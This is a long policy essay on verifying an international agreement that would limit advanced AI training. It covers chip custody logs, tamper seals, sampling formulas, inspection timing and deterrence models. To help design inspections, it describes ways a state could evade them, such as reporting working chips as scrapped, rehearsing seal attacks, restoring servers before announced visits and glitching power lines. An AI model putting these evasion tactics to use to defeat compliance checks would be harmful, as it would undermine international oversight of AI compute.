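A chip changes hands several times before it is used. One factory makes the silicon, others package it with its memory, and a server manufacturer mounts it on a board. An enclosure can only be fitted around the server once it is built, so until then, detecting tampering depends on the log and the chip's own fingerprint.

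A workable log would record the chip's fingerprint after its final factory test. The chip would travel to the server manufacturer in a sealed crate, and someone there would read the fingerprint again before fitting the enclosure. A third reading would follow when the server reached its rack. At each handover, both sides would sign for the serial number, the seal number, the time and the result. If a reading didn't match, the inspectors would know which leg of the journey to investigate.

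The most detailed rules for this are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would halt the most advanced AI development. Monitoring would begin where companies make the logic chips and their memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reached a declared data centre. States would submit a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of their chips, and update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval from the treaty body, whose inspectors could watch the move.

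Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates advanced packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore take the first reading of nearly every new AI chip.

At a later visit, the inspector would photograph the seals and compare them with the reference images, measure the enclosures with a reader that the owner has never held, and run the fingerprint test with new seeds. Two runs of the test take about six seconds per chip, so testing 100,000 chips one after another would take a week, and servers can run the test in parallel. Examining seals by hand takes far longer, at least until someone builds an equally fast reader for servers.

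### Repairs and failed chips

Large clusters break down often, which gives technicians regular reasons to open equipment and remove chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips stopped 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. Faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions, and faulty computation on the chips caused another 7.4%.

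At the same rate, 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would have about 29 interruptions a day, nearly nine of them caused by the chip or its memory. If the owner replaced a chip after each of those nine, that would be about 3,200 chips a year, or 3%. The real number could be lower, because some memory errors stop a program without harming the chip, or higher, because chips also fail outside training jobs.

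Other published figures are hard to reconcile with this one. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. If that refers to servers, an owner with 12,500 of them would have 250 to 625 failures a month. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have some kind of failure every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. These rates count different things, and an owner who wanted to exaggerate its breakdowns could find a source for almost any number.

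Only some failures require anyone to touch the hardware. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training, separates failures after which the same chips can resume training from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, a restart on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 chips, a restart resolved 73%. The inspecting party should ask operators to log the two kinds of failure separately, because a restart never justifies breaking a seal.

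Suppose 3,000 of an owner's 100,000 chips fail each year, but the owner reports 5,000 failures. The higher number would not look suspicious. If the owner may throw failed chips away, 2,000 working chips leave the register each year without anyone defeating a seal. The draft treaty requires clusters of 16 or more H100s, or the equivalent, to be declared, so the missing chips would be enough for more than a hundred such clusters.

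An owner could use scrapping to hide tampering as well as theft. If it ruined chips while practising how to open their enclosures, it could report them as burnt out and shred them. Repair is also a risk, because a chip sent to a workshop is out of the inspectors' sight, possibly with someone who has the tools to alter it. The safest rule is to treat a repaired chip as a new arrival, with a full check and a new record.

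Under the draft treaty, a broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the treaty body certified its destruction. Owners could not destroy chips without supervision, or salvage or resell their parts without permission. These rules would close most of the loophole. But the treaty body should certify a chip's destruction only if someone examined the chip for tampering beforehand, because destroying a chip also destroys any marks on it.

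A dead chip can't run the test that identifies it, a problem that the fingerprint research doesn't address. An owner could buy a burnt-out chip second-hand, copy a working chip's serial number onto it and hand it over in that chip's place. Inspectors therefore need at least one identifier that they can read without power, such as the package's surface, which they can compare with a close photograph taken at the first reading, or an enclosure with its own seal. A chip that won't start may also still be usable, because the fault may be a blown power component on the board that a technician could replace later.

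Daily repairs also fit badly with the 14 days' notice that the draft requires for every transfer. An agreement could solve this by providing for sealed spares at each site. When a unit failed, a technician would move it unopened into a locked cage under a camera, take a replacement from the spares and log both. At nine chips a day, about 270 would have built up by each monthly visit. Inspectors could photograph all of them, take a few apart and watch the rest being destroyed. Manufacturers may want faulty units back under warranty, so inspectors would also have to persuade them to accept an inspector's certificate instead.

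An honest owner will set aside some chips that still work, for sound engineering reasons. According to *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again even after repair, so the operator kept them out of large training runs. Chips set aside this way need seals and inspection visits as much as the ones in the racks.

Petrie and Aarne treat maintenance as part of the enclosure's design. They want engineers to start by studying how data centres carry out repairs, then either reduce the need for them or write access rules that stop anyone using a repair to disguise tampering. This part of the work probably most needs a data centre operator's help, because staff will soon make exceptions to a rule that doubles the time needed to replace a fan.

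### Where an indicator reveals nothing

A tamper indicator can only show changes made after its first reading, so inspectors would record a chip with a built-in back door as normal. Bellemare quotes a warning that one malicious employee at a manufacturer can compromise a component that ends up in many products. Physically unclonable functions help a little, because the manufacturer can't choose or predict the key they produce, but the chip can still contain a malicious circuit.

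Chips already in use have the same weakness on a larger scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, about 4.5 million of which it could not trace to a particular company. Owners have had unsupervised access to many of these chips for years. A seal fitted now would reveal only later tampering. Inspectors could check a sample for earlier tampering by comparing the chips with reference images, but they would have to trust that the rest were intact. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure chips before they can rely on built-in security features.

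Some attacks never touch the sealed part. Besides the software exploits already discussed, an attacker might glitch the supply voltage through power circuits outside the seal. If inspectors had sealed only the chip package, they would find it undamaged. Harrison and colleagues point out that attackers can use a board's voltage, reset lines and electromagnetic fields to break a system's security through the normal behaviour of unaltered chips.

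Harrison and colleagues recommend cryptography as the first defense against most board-level attacks. If chips encrypt and authenticate everything they send each other, an attacker who taps the wiring between them learns nothing useful and can't change the data unnoticed. Power regulators, clocks and reset lines can't encrypt anything, so they are the parts of a server that most need to be inside the seal, even though the seal will have to be broken whenever one of them fails.

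## Deciding how many chips to inspect, how often, and what to do with a broken seal

Checking 100,000 seals one by one would take one inspector about four years, so inspectors will examine a random sample and judge the rest from it. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's technical advisers in the 1970s put numbers on the amount of nuclear material that matters, the time inspectors have to detect its loss, the probability that they will detect it, and the probability of a false alarm. An agreement on AI chips would need its own version of all four before inspectors could rely on sampling.

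### The chance of finding one tampered chip

Suppose an owner has tampered with a fraction f of the chips at a site, and an inspector who examines a tampered chip always recognises it. A chip picked at random is untouched with probability 1 − f. At a large site, taking out one chip barely changes the mix, so the next pick has the same odds, and the chance that n picks all land on untouched chips is (1 − f)^n. The *detection probability*, meaning the chance of finding at least one tampered chip, is what remains:

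1 − (1 − f)^n

If the owner has tampered with 1% of the chips, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one tampered chip. If the owner has tampered with 10%, a sample of 29 is enough. When the tampered fraction is small, the sample needed is roughly 3 divided by that fraction. It doesn't depend on the size of the site, so 299 checks work as well on a million chips as on 100,000, provided the tampered fraction is the same.

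At a small site each pick does change the mix, and inspectors need the exact form. For a site with N chips, t of them tampered, it is:

1 − C(N − t, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. At a site with 200 chips, two of them tampered, the exact formula gives a sample of 155 chips, while the simpler one gives 299, more than the site has. With 1,000 chips and ten tampered, the exact sample is 258. At 100,000 chips it is 298, so the difference no longer matters. The IAEA also uses an approximation for nuclear inspections, which Krieger and Burr compare with the exact formula in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

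Inspectors should decide in advance how many chips to inspect, because giving each chip its own small chance of selection will sometimes select none. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives an example with 100 items, half of them bad. Picking exactly one item finds a bad one 50% of the time, but giving every item a 1% chance of selection finds at least one only 39.5% of the time.

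Inspectors should also choose individual chips at random across the site, rather than checking whole racks to save time. Suppose an owner has tampered with every chip in 14 of a site's 1,389 racks, or about 1% of the chips. Inspectors who check 299 chips chosen at random across the site have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If they instead check all 72 chips in each of four randomly chosen racks, they examine nearly as many chips but have only about a 4% chance. An owner that wanted to train a model would probably concentrate its tampering like this, because training needs chips with fast links to one another.

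Both sides need to trust the random selection of chips. If the owner learns the selection early, it can prepare those chips, and if inspectors choose freely, the owner may suspect them of picking chips to get at a customer's secrets. One solution is for each side to choose a secret number and hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which commits them to the number without revealing it. They then reveal both numbers and use the sum, which neither side can control alone, to generate the selection. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* counts an item that its holder can't produce as a bad one, and chip inspectors should adopt the same rule. Otherwise an owner could claim that any chip it didn't want inspected was away for repair.

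### When the check can miss

An inspector may look straight at a tampered chip and see nothing wrong. If d is the chance that a check notices a tampered chip, then each pick exposes the cheating with probability f × d, and the detection probability becomes:

1 − (1 − fd)^n

If 1% of chips have been tampered with and the check has a 50% chance of catching a tampered chip, inspectors need to check 598 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one, twice as many as with a perfect check. If the attacker's method always escapes the check, inspectors won't detect the tampering even if they check every chip.

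Arms control specialists use the same reasoning for other weapons. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) applies it to the search for nuclear warheads hidden among satellites and describes it as the well-known basis of many verification regimes, including the IAEA's. The paper can reasonably estimate d from the physics of a warhead's radiation. Estimates of d for a seal are less dependable, because the owner chooses how to attack it and will choose the method inspectors are least likely to notice.

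Inspectors could estimate d from the share of a test team's planted fakes they catch. The estimate should be based on the best attack anyone has found, since an average would include clumsy attacks that a state would never try. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a state can rehearse in secret on replicas and use only the attacks that work reliably. A measured d is therefore an upper limit on how well the check would work against a state that had practised more than the test team.

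The formula also assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of detecting the tampering on each tampered chip they check. That is reasonable if the attacker's main risk is making a mistake on an individual chip, but not if inspectors are unsure whether their check can detect the owner's method at all. Suppose they think it equally likely that the check always catches the method and that it never does. Their average d is still one half, but they have only a 50% chance of detection, whether they check 598 chips or every chip at the site.

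In that case, a different kind of check helps more than a larger sample. Inspectors might examine 299 seals on site and send 30 chips to a laboratory that would detect 90% of tampered chips, however the tampering was done. If 1% of the chips have been tampered with, the laboratory sample alone has about a 24% chance of catching at least one at each visit. Over twelve monthly visits the chance rises to 96%, if the tampered chips stay in place. If the examination destroys the chips, the site loses 360 a year, worth about 11 million dollars at 30,000 dollars each, or 0.36% of the value of its 100,000 chips.

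### How small a violation to look for

Sampling is better at detecting widespread tampering than tampering with a few chips. At a site of 100,000 chips, inspecting a sample of 299 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip if there are 1,000, but only a 26% chance if there are 100 and 3% if there are ten. An owner that understands this will tamper with as few chips as its purpose requires. The inspecting party therefore has to decide the smallest number of tampered chips worth finding, as the IAEA did for uranium and plutonium with its significant quantities. Krieger and Burr explain that the agency bases its sample sizes on the chance of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a significant quantity.

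The effort depends heavily on that decision. This table assumes 100,000 chips at one site, a check that always works, a target of 95% and five minutes per check.

| Smallest violation worth finding | Chips to check | Inspector hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 29 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 chips | 298 | 25 |
| 100 chips | about 2,950 | about 250 |
| 16 chips | about 17,100 | about 1,400 |

The smallest violation in the table, 16 chips, is also the size at which owners must declare a cluster under the draft treaty to halt advanced AI development. That threshold is sensible for a register, but if it were used for seal checks, inspectors would have to examine a sixth of the site's chips at every visit.

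Nobody has settled what the threshold should be. Cankaya leaves open whether a cheat would need several covert training runs to defeat an agreement's purpose, and at what scale. Baker (2023) assumes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. For comparison, he notes that Google trained its PaLM language model on about 6,000 chips over two months. The later report by Baker and colleagues concerns activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A threshold of 1,000 chips would leave some margin below these figures. Each generation of faster chips or more efficient training methods would shrink that margin, so the parties would have to revise the threshold.

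The threshold should apply to a state's whole stock of chips. An owner with ten sites of 100,000 chips could tamper with 100 at each, or 1,000 in total. Inspectors who checked 298 chips at every site would still have about a 95% chance of finding one, because the small chances at each site add up. But if they visited only three of the ten, their chance would fall to about 59%.

To catch a violation of the same size, inspectors must sample more chips from a larger stock, because the tampered fraction is smaller. For a hypothetical world stock of 2.5 billion chips, Baker finds that inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90% chance of catching a serious violation. Applying the same formula to Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million existing chips, with 10,000 as the smallest violation, gives about 4,650 chips per round of inspections, or 56,000 a year with monthly rounds. According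 to Baker, the IAEA verified 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. Inspecting 56,000 chips a year would be demanding, but that is about twice the number of seals the IAEA verified.

Inspections also interrupt the chips' work. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, a deliberately pessimistic guess. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 1% of its annual capacity to monthly checks of 299 chips. If inspectors only had to stop the chip's own eight-chip server for an hour, the loss would be about 0.003%. Operators will care which figure is closer to the truth, and engineers could find out before negotiations by timing trial inspections with a few volunteers.

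### How often to visit

A broken seal stays broken, so unless the owner removes the chip, inspectors who visit once a year are as likely to find it as inspectors who come the next day. The longer wait does give the owner more time to gain from the tampering.

Suppose an owner disables the restrictions on some chips and starts a 60-day training run. If inspectors visit at random times, on average T days apart, the chance of at least one visit during the run is 1 − e^(−60/T).

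| Average time between random visits | Chance of a visit during the 60 days | Chance of a visit in the first 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 month | 86% | 63% |
| 3 months | 49% | 28% |
| 1 year | 15% | 8% |

These are the chances of a visit. The chances of detecting tampering are lower if inspectors check only a sample of the chips or if their checks can miss tampering. Even with monthly visits, inspectors would arrive in the first half of the run less than two-thirds of the time.

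The timing of inspections matters because a finished model is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive that Baker and colleagues price at 90 dollars. Once the owner has made copies, seizing or even destroying the chips won't eliminate the model. Evidence of tampering found after that point can still justify a penalty, but it can't undo the owner's gain. A partly trained model may be useful too, so the gain may start before the training run ends.

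*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes enforcing rules on large training runs by inspecting the chips used for them, suggests two ways to avoid detecting violations too late. Inspectors could set the threshold for a violation below the amount of computing that worries them, and they could sample chips on a rolling basis, so that they would detect a run of the worrying size before it finished. For seals, this means sampling enough chips to detect broken seals on a group that could do only a fraction of the forbidden work. If 10,000 chips could finish a run in 60 days, inspectors might size their sample to detect broken seals on as few as 2,000.

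An owner might respond by using fewer chips for longer. This would help it little, because inspectors would have more visits in which to find them. With 299 checks a month, inspectors would find a tampered chip about six times on average, whether the owner used 1,000 for two months or 500 for four. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates that the tactic lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. The tactic also delays the owner's model, which benefits the other side.

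Where even weekly visits would be too slow, inspectors can stay on site. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The paper studies 33 arms control treaties and favours continuous monitoring of AI computing, with visits as a backstop that an anomaly can trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further by requiring continuous on-site verification at declared clusters. If the treaty body decided that its methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.

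That rule is expensive, but it covers a case that sampling cannot. If a red team discovers an attack that leaves no mark, d falls to zero and no schedule of visits can compensate. Inspectors can still check whether a machine is running without relying on its seal.

Counting chips needs fewer visits than checking them for tampering. Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that about 70 visits a month for every million exported chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of any one chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. He puts the cost at $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 a visit. These figures look far better than the ones above because an auditor who counts servers covers the whole site in one visit. But a tampered chip in its declared slot would pass the count, so Grunewald's estimate applies to smuggling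 and not to seals.

### Fixed dates and short notice

Fixed inspection dates keep the gap between visits within the limit the parties agreed. If inspectors come on the first of every month, a 60-day run always overlaps with a visit, whereas random visits averaging one a month miss it 14% of the time. But if they come on the first of every quarter, an owner can start the run the day after a visit and finish about a month before the next one. Random visits averaging one a quarter would fall within that run about half the time.

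Fixed dates also let the owner prepare. Suppose an owner has tampered with 1,000 chips in 125 servers, and ten technicians can each restore one server an hour well enough to pass inspection. They would finish in 12.5 hours if given 24 hours' notice. With two hours' notice, they could restore only 20 servers, leaving 840 tampered chips, and a sample of 299 would still have a 92% chance of including at least one. The technicians' speed is invented, but inspectors could measure how long it takes to restore a test server, and negotiators could then set a notice period shorter than that.

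Nuclear inspections have moved to shorter notice. Under the agreements that most states first accepted, inspectors had to give 24 hours' notice for certain inspections, according to Baker. States that also adopt an Additional Protocol accept two hours, or less in exceptional cases. For chips, Baker recommends short notice, random timing and a minimum period that each chip must stay at a storage site. The minimum stay would prevent an owner from claiming that whatever the inspectors asked to see had just been shipped.

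Annual quotas can undo the benefit of random timing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes New START's 18 inspections a year as a suggestive precedent for data centres, because the visits were few, highly structured and concerned with counting specific hardware. But if 18 visits were spread at random over 30 data centres, each data centre would have only about a 9% chance of being visited during a 60-day run. Once inspectors had used all 18, the owner would also know that no more visits could come until January. An agreement could avoid this by counting visits over a rolling twelve months, or by holding a few in reserve that don't count towards the limit.

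A mix of random and announced visits may suit data centres best. Inspectors could visit on a randomly chosen day in each calendar month, so that the owner can't predict the date and no gap exceeds two months. They should also make a few extra random visits, so that every remaining day has some chance of an inspection even after that month's visit. Otherwise, an owner inspected on the 2nd could tamper with chips for the rest of the month without risking another surprise visit. Announced visits could coincide with planned maintenance, when the owner opens racks anyway and inspectors can watch the work and fit new seals.

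### Broken seals at an honest site

A seal can break by accident, for example if a technician catches it with a trolley or a hot cable loosens it. If accidents break 0.1% of seals a year, a site with 100,000 seals will have about 100 accidental breaks a year. Inspectors who check 299 seals at random once a year would find at least one of these on about one visit in four.

An inspector who compares photographs strictly will notice more tampering, but will also flag more seals that are only dusty or scratched. Suppose an inspector flags 1% of intact seals. A sample of 299 would then produce about three false flags per visit, as many flags as 1,000 tampered chips would produce. At an honest site, 95% of visits would end with at least one flagged seal, and inspectors would soon stop taking flags seriously.

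A second check with a different method removes most of these false flags. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* takes this approach, following up a suspicious satellite with a second measurement that looks for a gamma-ray afterglow. For chips, another inspector could compare the seal with an untouched one while a colleague measured the enclosure or ran the fingerprint test. If the second method also wrongly flags one intact item in a hundred, and its errors are independent of the first inspector's, false flags fall from three a visit to about one every thirty visits. The second method will also miss some real tampering, so inspectors should record seals that failed only the first check.

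Some seals will still break by accident, so one broken seal is weak evidence of tampering. Suppose the inspectors examine another 1,000 seals. At an honest site with the accident rate above, they should find about one more broken seal. At a site where the owner has also tampered with 1% of the chips and left a visible sign on each, they should find about eleven. If they open a full investigation when they find five or more, they will wrongly investigate an honest site about 0.4% of the time and miss the dishonest one about 1.5% of the time. If they notice only half of the tampered chips, they will miss the dishonest site more than a quarter of the time, so they would need a larger second sample.

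This works only if someone has measured the accident rate. Cankaya says that an inspection system must be tested to identify typical false alarms and their causes. If accidents reliably average 100 a year, chance alone will move the total by about ten in either direction, and an owner that broke 20 extra seals and called them accidents might get away with it. If nobody knows whether the true rate is 50 or 200, the owner could disguise many more. Even so, at 100 disguised chips a year, collecting 1,000 would take ten years, by which time the earliest would be scrap.

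Owners should also have to report a broken seal within hours of noticing it. An honest owner has good reason to do this, because its technicians see the racks every day and an accident looks more innocent when the owner reports it first. If inspectors find a broken seal weeks after the break, in a rack that technicians have serviced since, the owner has already breached procedure, whatever caused the break.

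### From a broken seal to a finding

Cankaya warns that if inspectors accept malfunction as an explanation every time, cheats have an excuse and the risk of discovery no longer deters them. But if inspectors treat every technical fault as a deliberate violation, false accusations will destroy the agreement. He cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of where ambiguous technical signs can lead. He proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that reliably ends in a verdict of either error or malice.

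A workable series for seals might run as follows:

1. The inspector leaves the broken seal where it is, photographs it with the owner's representative present, and puts a fresh seal over it, so that neither side can later accuse the other of altering the evidence.
2. A second inspector re-checks the seal and the chip by another method, and both sides sign the result.
3. The owner explains the damage by an agreed deadline and hands over the repair log and the camera footage for that rack.
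4. If the explanation doesn't fit the records, inspectors check more seals, starting with the same rack, the same repair crew and the same delivery of chips.
5. A laboratory that both sides accept takes the chip apart and looks for changes to the silicon or the package.
6. The owner switches off the suspect machines until the inspectors reach a conclusion.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar sequence of responses to any ambiguous finding. The first step is to request clarification, and they cite arms control research that recommends a standing commission of experts from both sides to deal promptly with misunderstandings and technical violations. Inspectors then investigate by sampling the site or activity in question at a higher rate. This also burdens the owner, which gives honest owners a reason to handle seals carefully. Nuclear inspectors can respond similarly by measuring a facility's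 whole inventory again. According to Baker, that may take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks at a large plant. Ten chip inspectors could re-check a site's 1,389 rack seals in less than two working days, but they would need about five months for 100,000 individual seals unless they had faster readers.

Beyond that, Baker and colleagues would allow more intrusive methods than the agreement normally permits, and in extreme cases a precautionary pause, in which the owner turns off some or all of its clusters. A pause assures the inspectors that the declared chips are doing nothing forbidden. But at the 2 dollars an hour they assume for an H100, a site of 100,000 chips would lose 4.8 million dollars a day. If 100 seals a year broke by accident, pausing the whole site for a day each time would cost 480 million dollars. Pausing only the affected rack would cost about 3,500 dollars a day, so an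 agreement could make that automatic and keep the wider pause for cases where the second sample also looks bad.

The steps need deadlines because a suspected training run continues while the parties argue. If an owner takes two weeks to find its camera footage, nearly a quarter of a 60-day run has passed. Pausing a single rack at the first step would remove the owner's incentive to stall over that rack, but not over the rest of the site.

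Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally, and propose automatic triggers so that verification doesn't depend on one state accusing another. Such a trigger could be a rule that inspectors check a larger sample of chips after finding a certain number of broken seals. They also find that treaties with many parties use inspectors from an international organisation about ten times as often as treaties between two states, and argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

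Inspectors may still be unable to tell a fault from malice after all six steps. Laboratory evidence can show that someone cut a wire inside a chip, and so rule out an accident, but it doesn't identify who cut it. The owner may blame a thief who wanted its models, a foreign intelligence service that wanted to discredit it, or the inspectors. Baker thinks attribution would be manageable, because every chip belongs to a known facility, owner and state, and security rules along the supply chain would make it difficult to steal one secretly. Footage and paired inspectors would also help. Cankaya suggests that an owner could insist on inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

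Inspectors could also interview specialists who might know of tampering. Altering thousands of chips without leaving a trace takes rare skills, and one academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Inspectors might therefore know whom to ask, and could offer those people a protected way to report what they had seen. A state could still keep a loyal team quiet, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that no tampering had occurred.

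Some cases will remain unresolved, and an agreement needs a rule for them too. Inspectors can stop trusting the chip and have the owner replace it, whoever was at fault. Baker and colleagues also suggest applying part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that a state can't build up a large violation from many small ones that nobody can prove. Inspectors could apply that rule to a running total of unexplained breaks. If a site's accident rate predicts 100 broken seals a year and its owner convincingly explains 90 of them, the other ten are tolerable, unless they are all in racks that share one fast network, which would justify opening the chips.

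## When inspected tamper evidence is enough against a state

Inspectors who check a sample of chips can have a good chance of catching a state that tampers with them. Whether this deters the state depends on what it would lose if caught and what it hopes to gain by tampering.

### The condition for deterrence

The idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010) considered parties who distrust one another but want to calculate something together, such as two hospitals that want to count the patients they share without showing each other their records. Cryptographers had usually assumed that a dishonest party was either semi-honest, following the agreed procedure but learning what it can along the way, or malicious, willing to do anything. A covert adversary may also cheat in any way, but the honest parties have a fixed chance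 of catching it. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) calls this chance the deterrence factor and explains that procedures that rely on it can be much more efficient than those that defend against a malicious party.

In one common technique, one party prepares ten scrambled copies of the calculation. The other opens nine at random to check them, then uses the tenth. A cheat who altered one copy escapes only if that copy stays closed, so the deterrence factor is 90%. Inspectors who choose chips at random rely on the same principle, because an owner who cheats must do so before knowing which chips they will examine.

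Cankaya applies the model to agreements on AI. He says that a party will not cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the cost of getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. With p for the chance, C for the cost and G for the gain, the condition is:

p × C > G

This version assumes that a cheating state keeps its gain even when inspectors catch it. If discovery also takes the gain away, the state profits only when it goes undetected, and the condition becomes p × C > (1 − p) × G. With a 95% chance of detection, the penalty C then has to exceed only about 5% of the gain G, compared with 105% if the state keeps the gain. Inspectors who arrive before a forbidden training run ends can therefore deter a state with a much smaller threat than inspectors who arrive after the state has copied the model.

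Cryptography supplies only p. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (2020) notes that Aumann and Lindell's work does not consider what happens after cheating is detected. According to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), people who use the model assume in practice that the risk of a financial or reputational penalty is enough to deter cheating. That is a fair assumption about a company that wants more contracts, but a state faces a serious penalty only if other governments impose one. Baker and colleagues list options including breaking the same rules in return, sanctions, export controls, withdrawing security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. They note that these measures hurt both sides, so a state may doubt that anyone would use them.

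The penalty for getting caught also depends on whether the cheating can be proved to others. In the basic model, an honest party that catches a cheat can't prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi (2012), in *Calling Out Cheaters*, added a certificate that the honest party can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. They believe that public humiliation or legal consequences would deter cheating so much more strongly that even a small chance of detection would be enough. A broken seal is weaker proof because the state can say that the inspectors broke it, though photographs and reports signed by both sides come closer to such a certificate. Even perfect proof doesn't oblige a government to act. North Korea still built a bomb after cutting the seals at Yongbyon, which nobody disputed it had done.

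### A state that can rehearse

In the cryptographic model, practice doesn't help a cheater, because the other party's random choice fixes the deterrence factor. For chips, random selection fixes only the chance that inspectors examine a tampered chip. A state can still practice tampering to lower the chance that inspectors notice it.

Suppose a state has 100,000 declared chips and alters 10,000 of them for a 60-day training run. Inspectors visit at random times, on average once a month, and check 299 chips each time. The table shows how the state's chance of getting caught during the run, and the penalty needed to deter it, depend on the state's skill.

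| Chance that a check notices a tampered chip | Chance that inspectors catch the state during the run | Penalty needed if the state keeps its gain | Penalty needed if it loses its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 1.2 times the gain | 0.2 times the gain |
| 1% | 40% | 2.5 times the gain | 1.5 times the gain |
| 0.1% | 6% | 17 times the gain | 16 times the gain |

In the top row, the only real uncertainty is whether inspectors visit during the run. The state could move to the middle row by rehearsing its attack on 300 copies. If its own examiners notice nothing, it can be about 95% confident that a check would catch fewer than 1% of tampered chips. Rehearsing on 3,000 copies could move it to the bottom row. Even if each copy used a real 30,000-dollar chip, that would cost 90 million dollars, which is affordable for a state that owns 3 billion dollars' worth of chips.

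The state's confidence is justified only if its examiners are as good as the real inspectors. Inspectors can make that harder to judge by changing their methods between visits. They can also keep photographs and sample chips for later study. Cankaya similarly suggests that analysts could use newer software to recheck records of what chips have computed, so a cheat would have to defeat tools that don't exist yet. He also argues that rehearsal doesn't remove all the risk, because the state has to get past every layer of protection at once, each time it tries.

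One such layer could be a log of when each device powers on and off. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest this in *Part III*, their report on the international uses of flexHEG (the enclosed guarantee processor described earlier). Inspectors would ask the owner to explain any gaps. An attacker who needs to switch a chip off to open its enclosure would have to fake a reason as well as repair the enclosure. The log helps only if the attack doesn't also give the state control of it.

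Owning the building gives the state further advantages. Its guards decide who enters at night, its electricians supply power to the cameras, and its staff can delay an inspector at the gate. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together to deceive the inspectors, so the guards' testimony is worthless. However, such tight control also makes it harder for the state to blame a broken seal on thieves or foreign agents, since it would have to explain how they got past its guards.

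### How much a state might hope to gain

Aarne and Petrie use game theory to ask when two rival powers would keep an agreement on AI. They set the value of both sides complying at 1. If one side secretly breaks the rules, they assume that the other eventually notices and abandons the agreement too, which leads to an unrestricted race. W is the value of winning that race, D the probability that it ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and q the chance that the side that cheated first wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. A state then has no reason to cheat if:

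W × (1 − D) × q < 1

The penalty for cheating here is the race that follows. Inspections deter cheating by lowering q, the cheating state's chance of winning that race, because a state caught early has a smaller lead. If inspectors catch it almost at once, q is close to 50%.

For example, Aarne and Petrie value winning at 1.5 and put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. With those values, the state should comply unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. They consider it plausible that verification could detect cheating quickly enough to make such odds very unlikely.

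They acknowledge that the result depends heavily on W. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. They say that W could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in direct proportion to their size. At 10, the state should cheat if it has more than an 11% chance of winning, so even instant detection would not deter it. A greater fear of catastrophe raises the threshold. If winning is worth 2 but the race has a one in three chance of ending in disaster, the threshold returns to 75%.

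These figures are assumptions, and governments would probably disagree about all of them. Aarne and Petrie also point out that the model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, although most states would prefer defeat by other humans to destruction. If losing is worth half as much as compliance, the threshold in their example falls from 74% to 61%, because a state that fears losing less has more reason to gamble.

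Better seals can make discovery more likely and earlier, but they can't change how much a government wants to win or how much it fears a race. A treaty could do more to change these motives by offering states that comply a share of AI's benefits. Aarne and Petrie suggest concessions of this kind to persuade a leading state to join.

### Four views of how much protection is enough

Ansari, Cankaya, Aarne and Petrie, and Baker and colleagues all propose physical inspections, and none relies on seals alone. They differ mainly in how long they would let a state go between inspections and in what they expect the hardware to do during that time.

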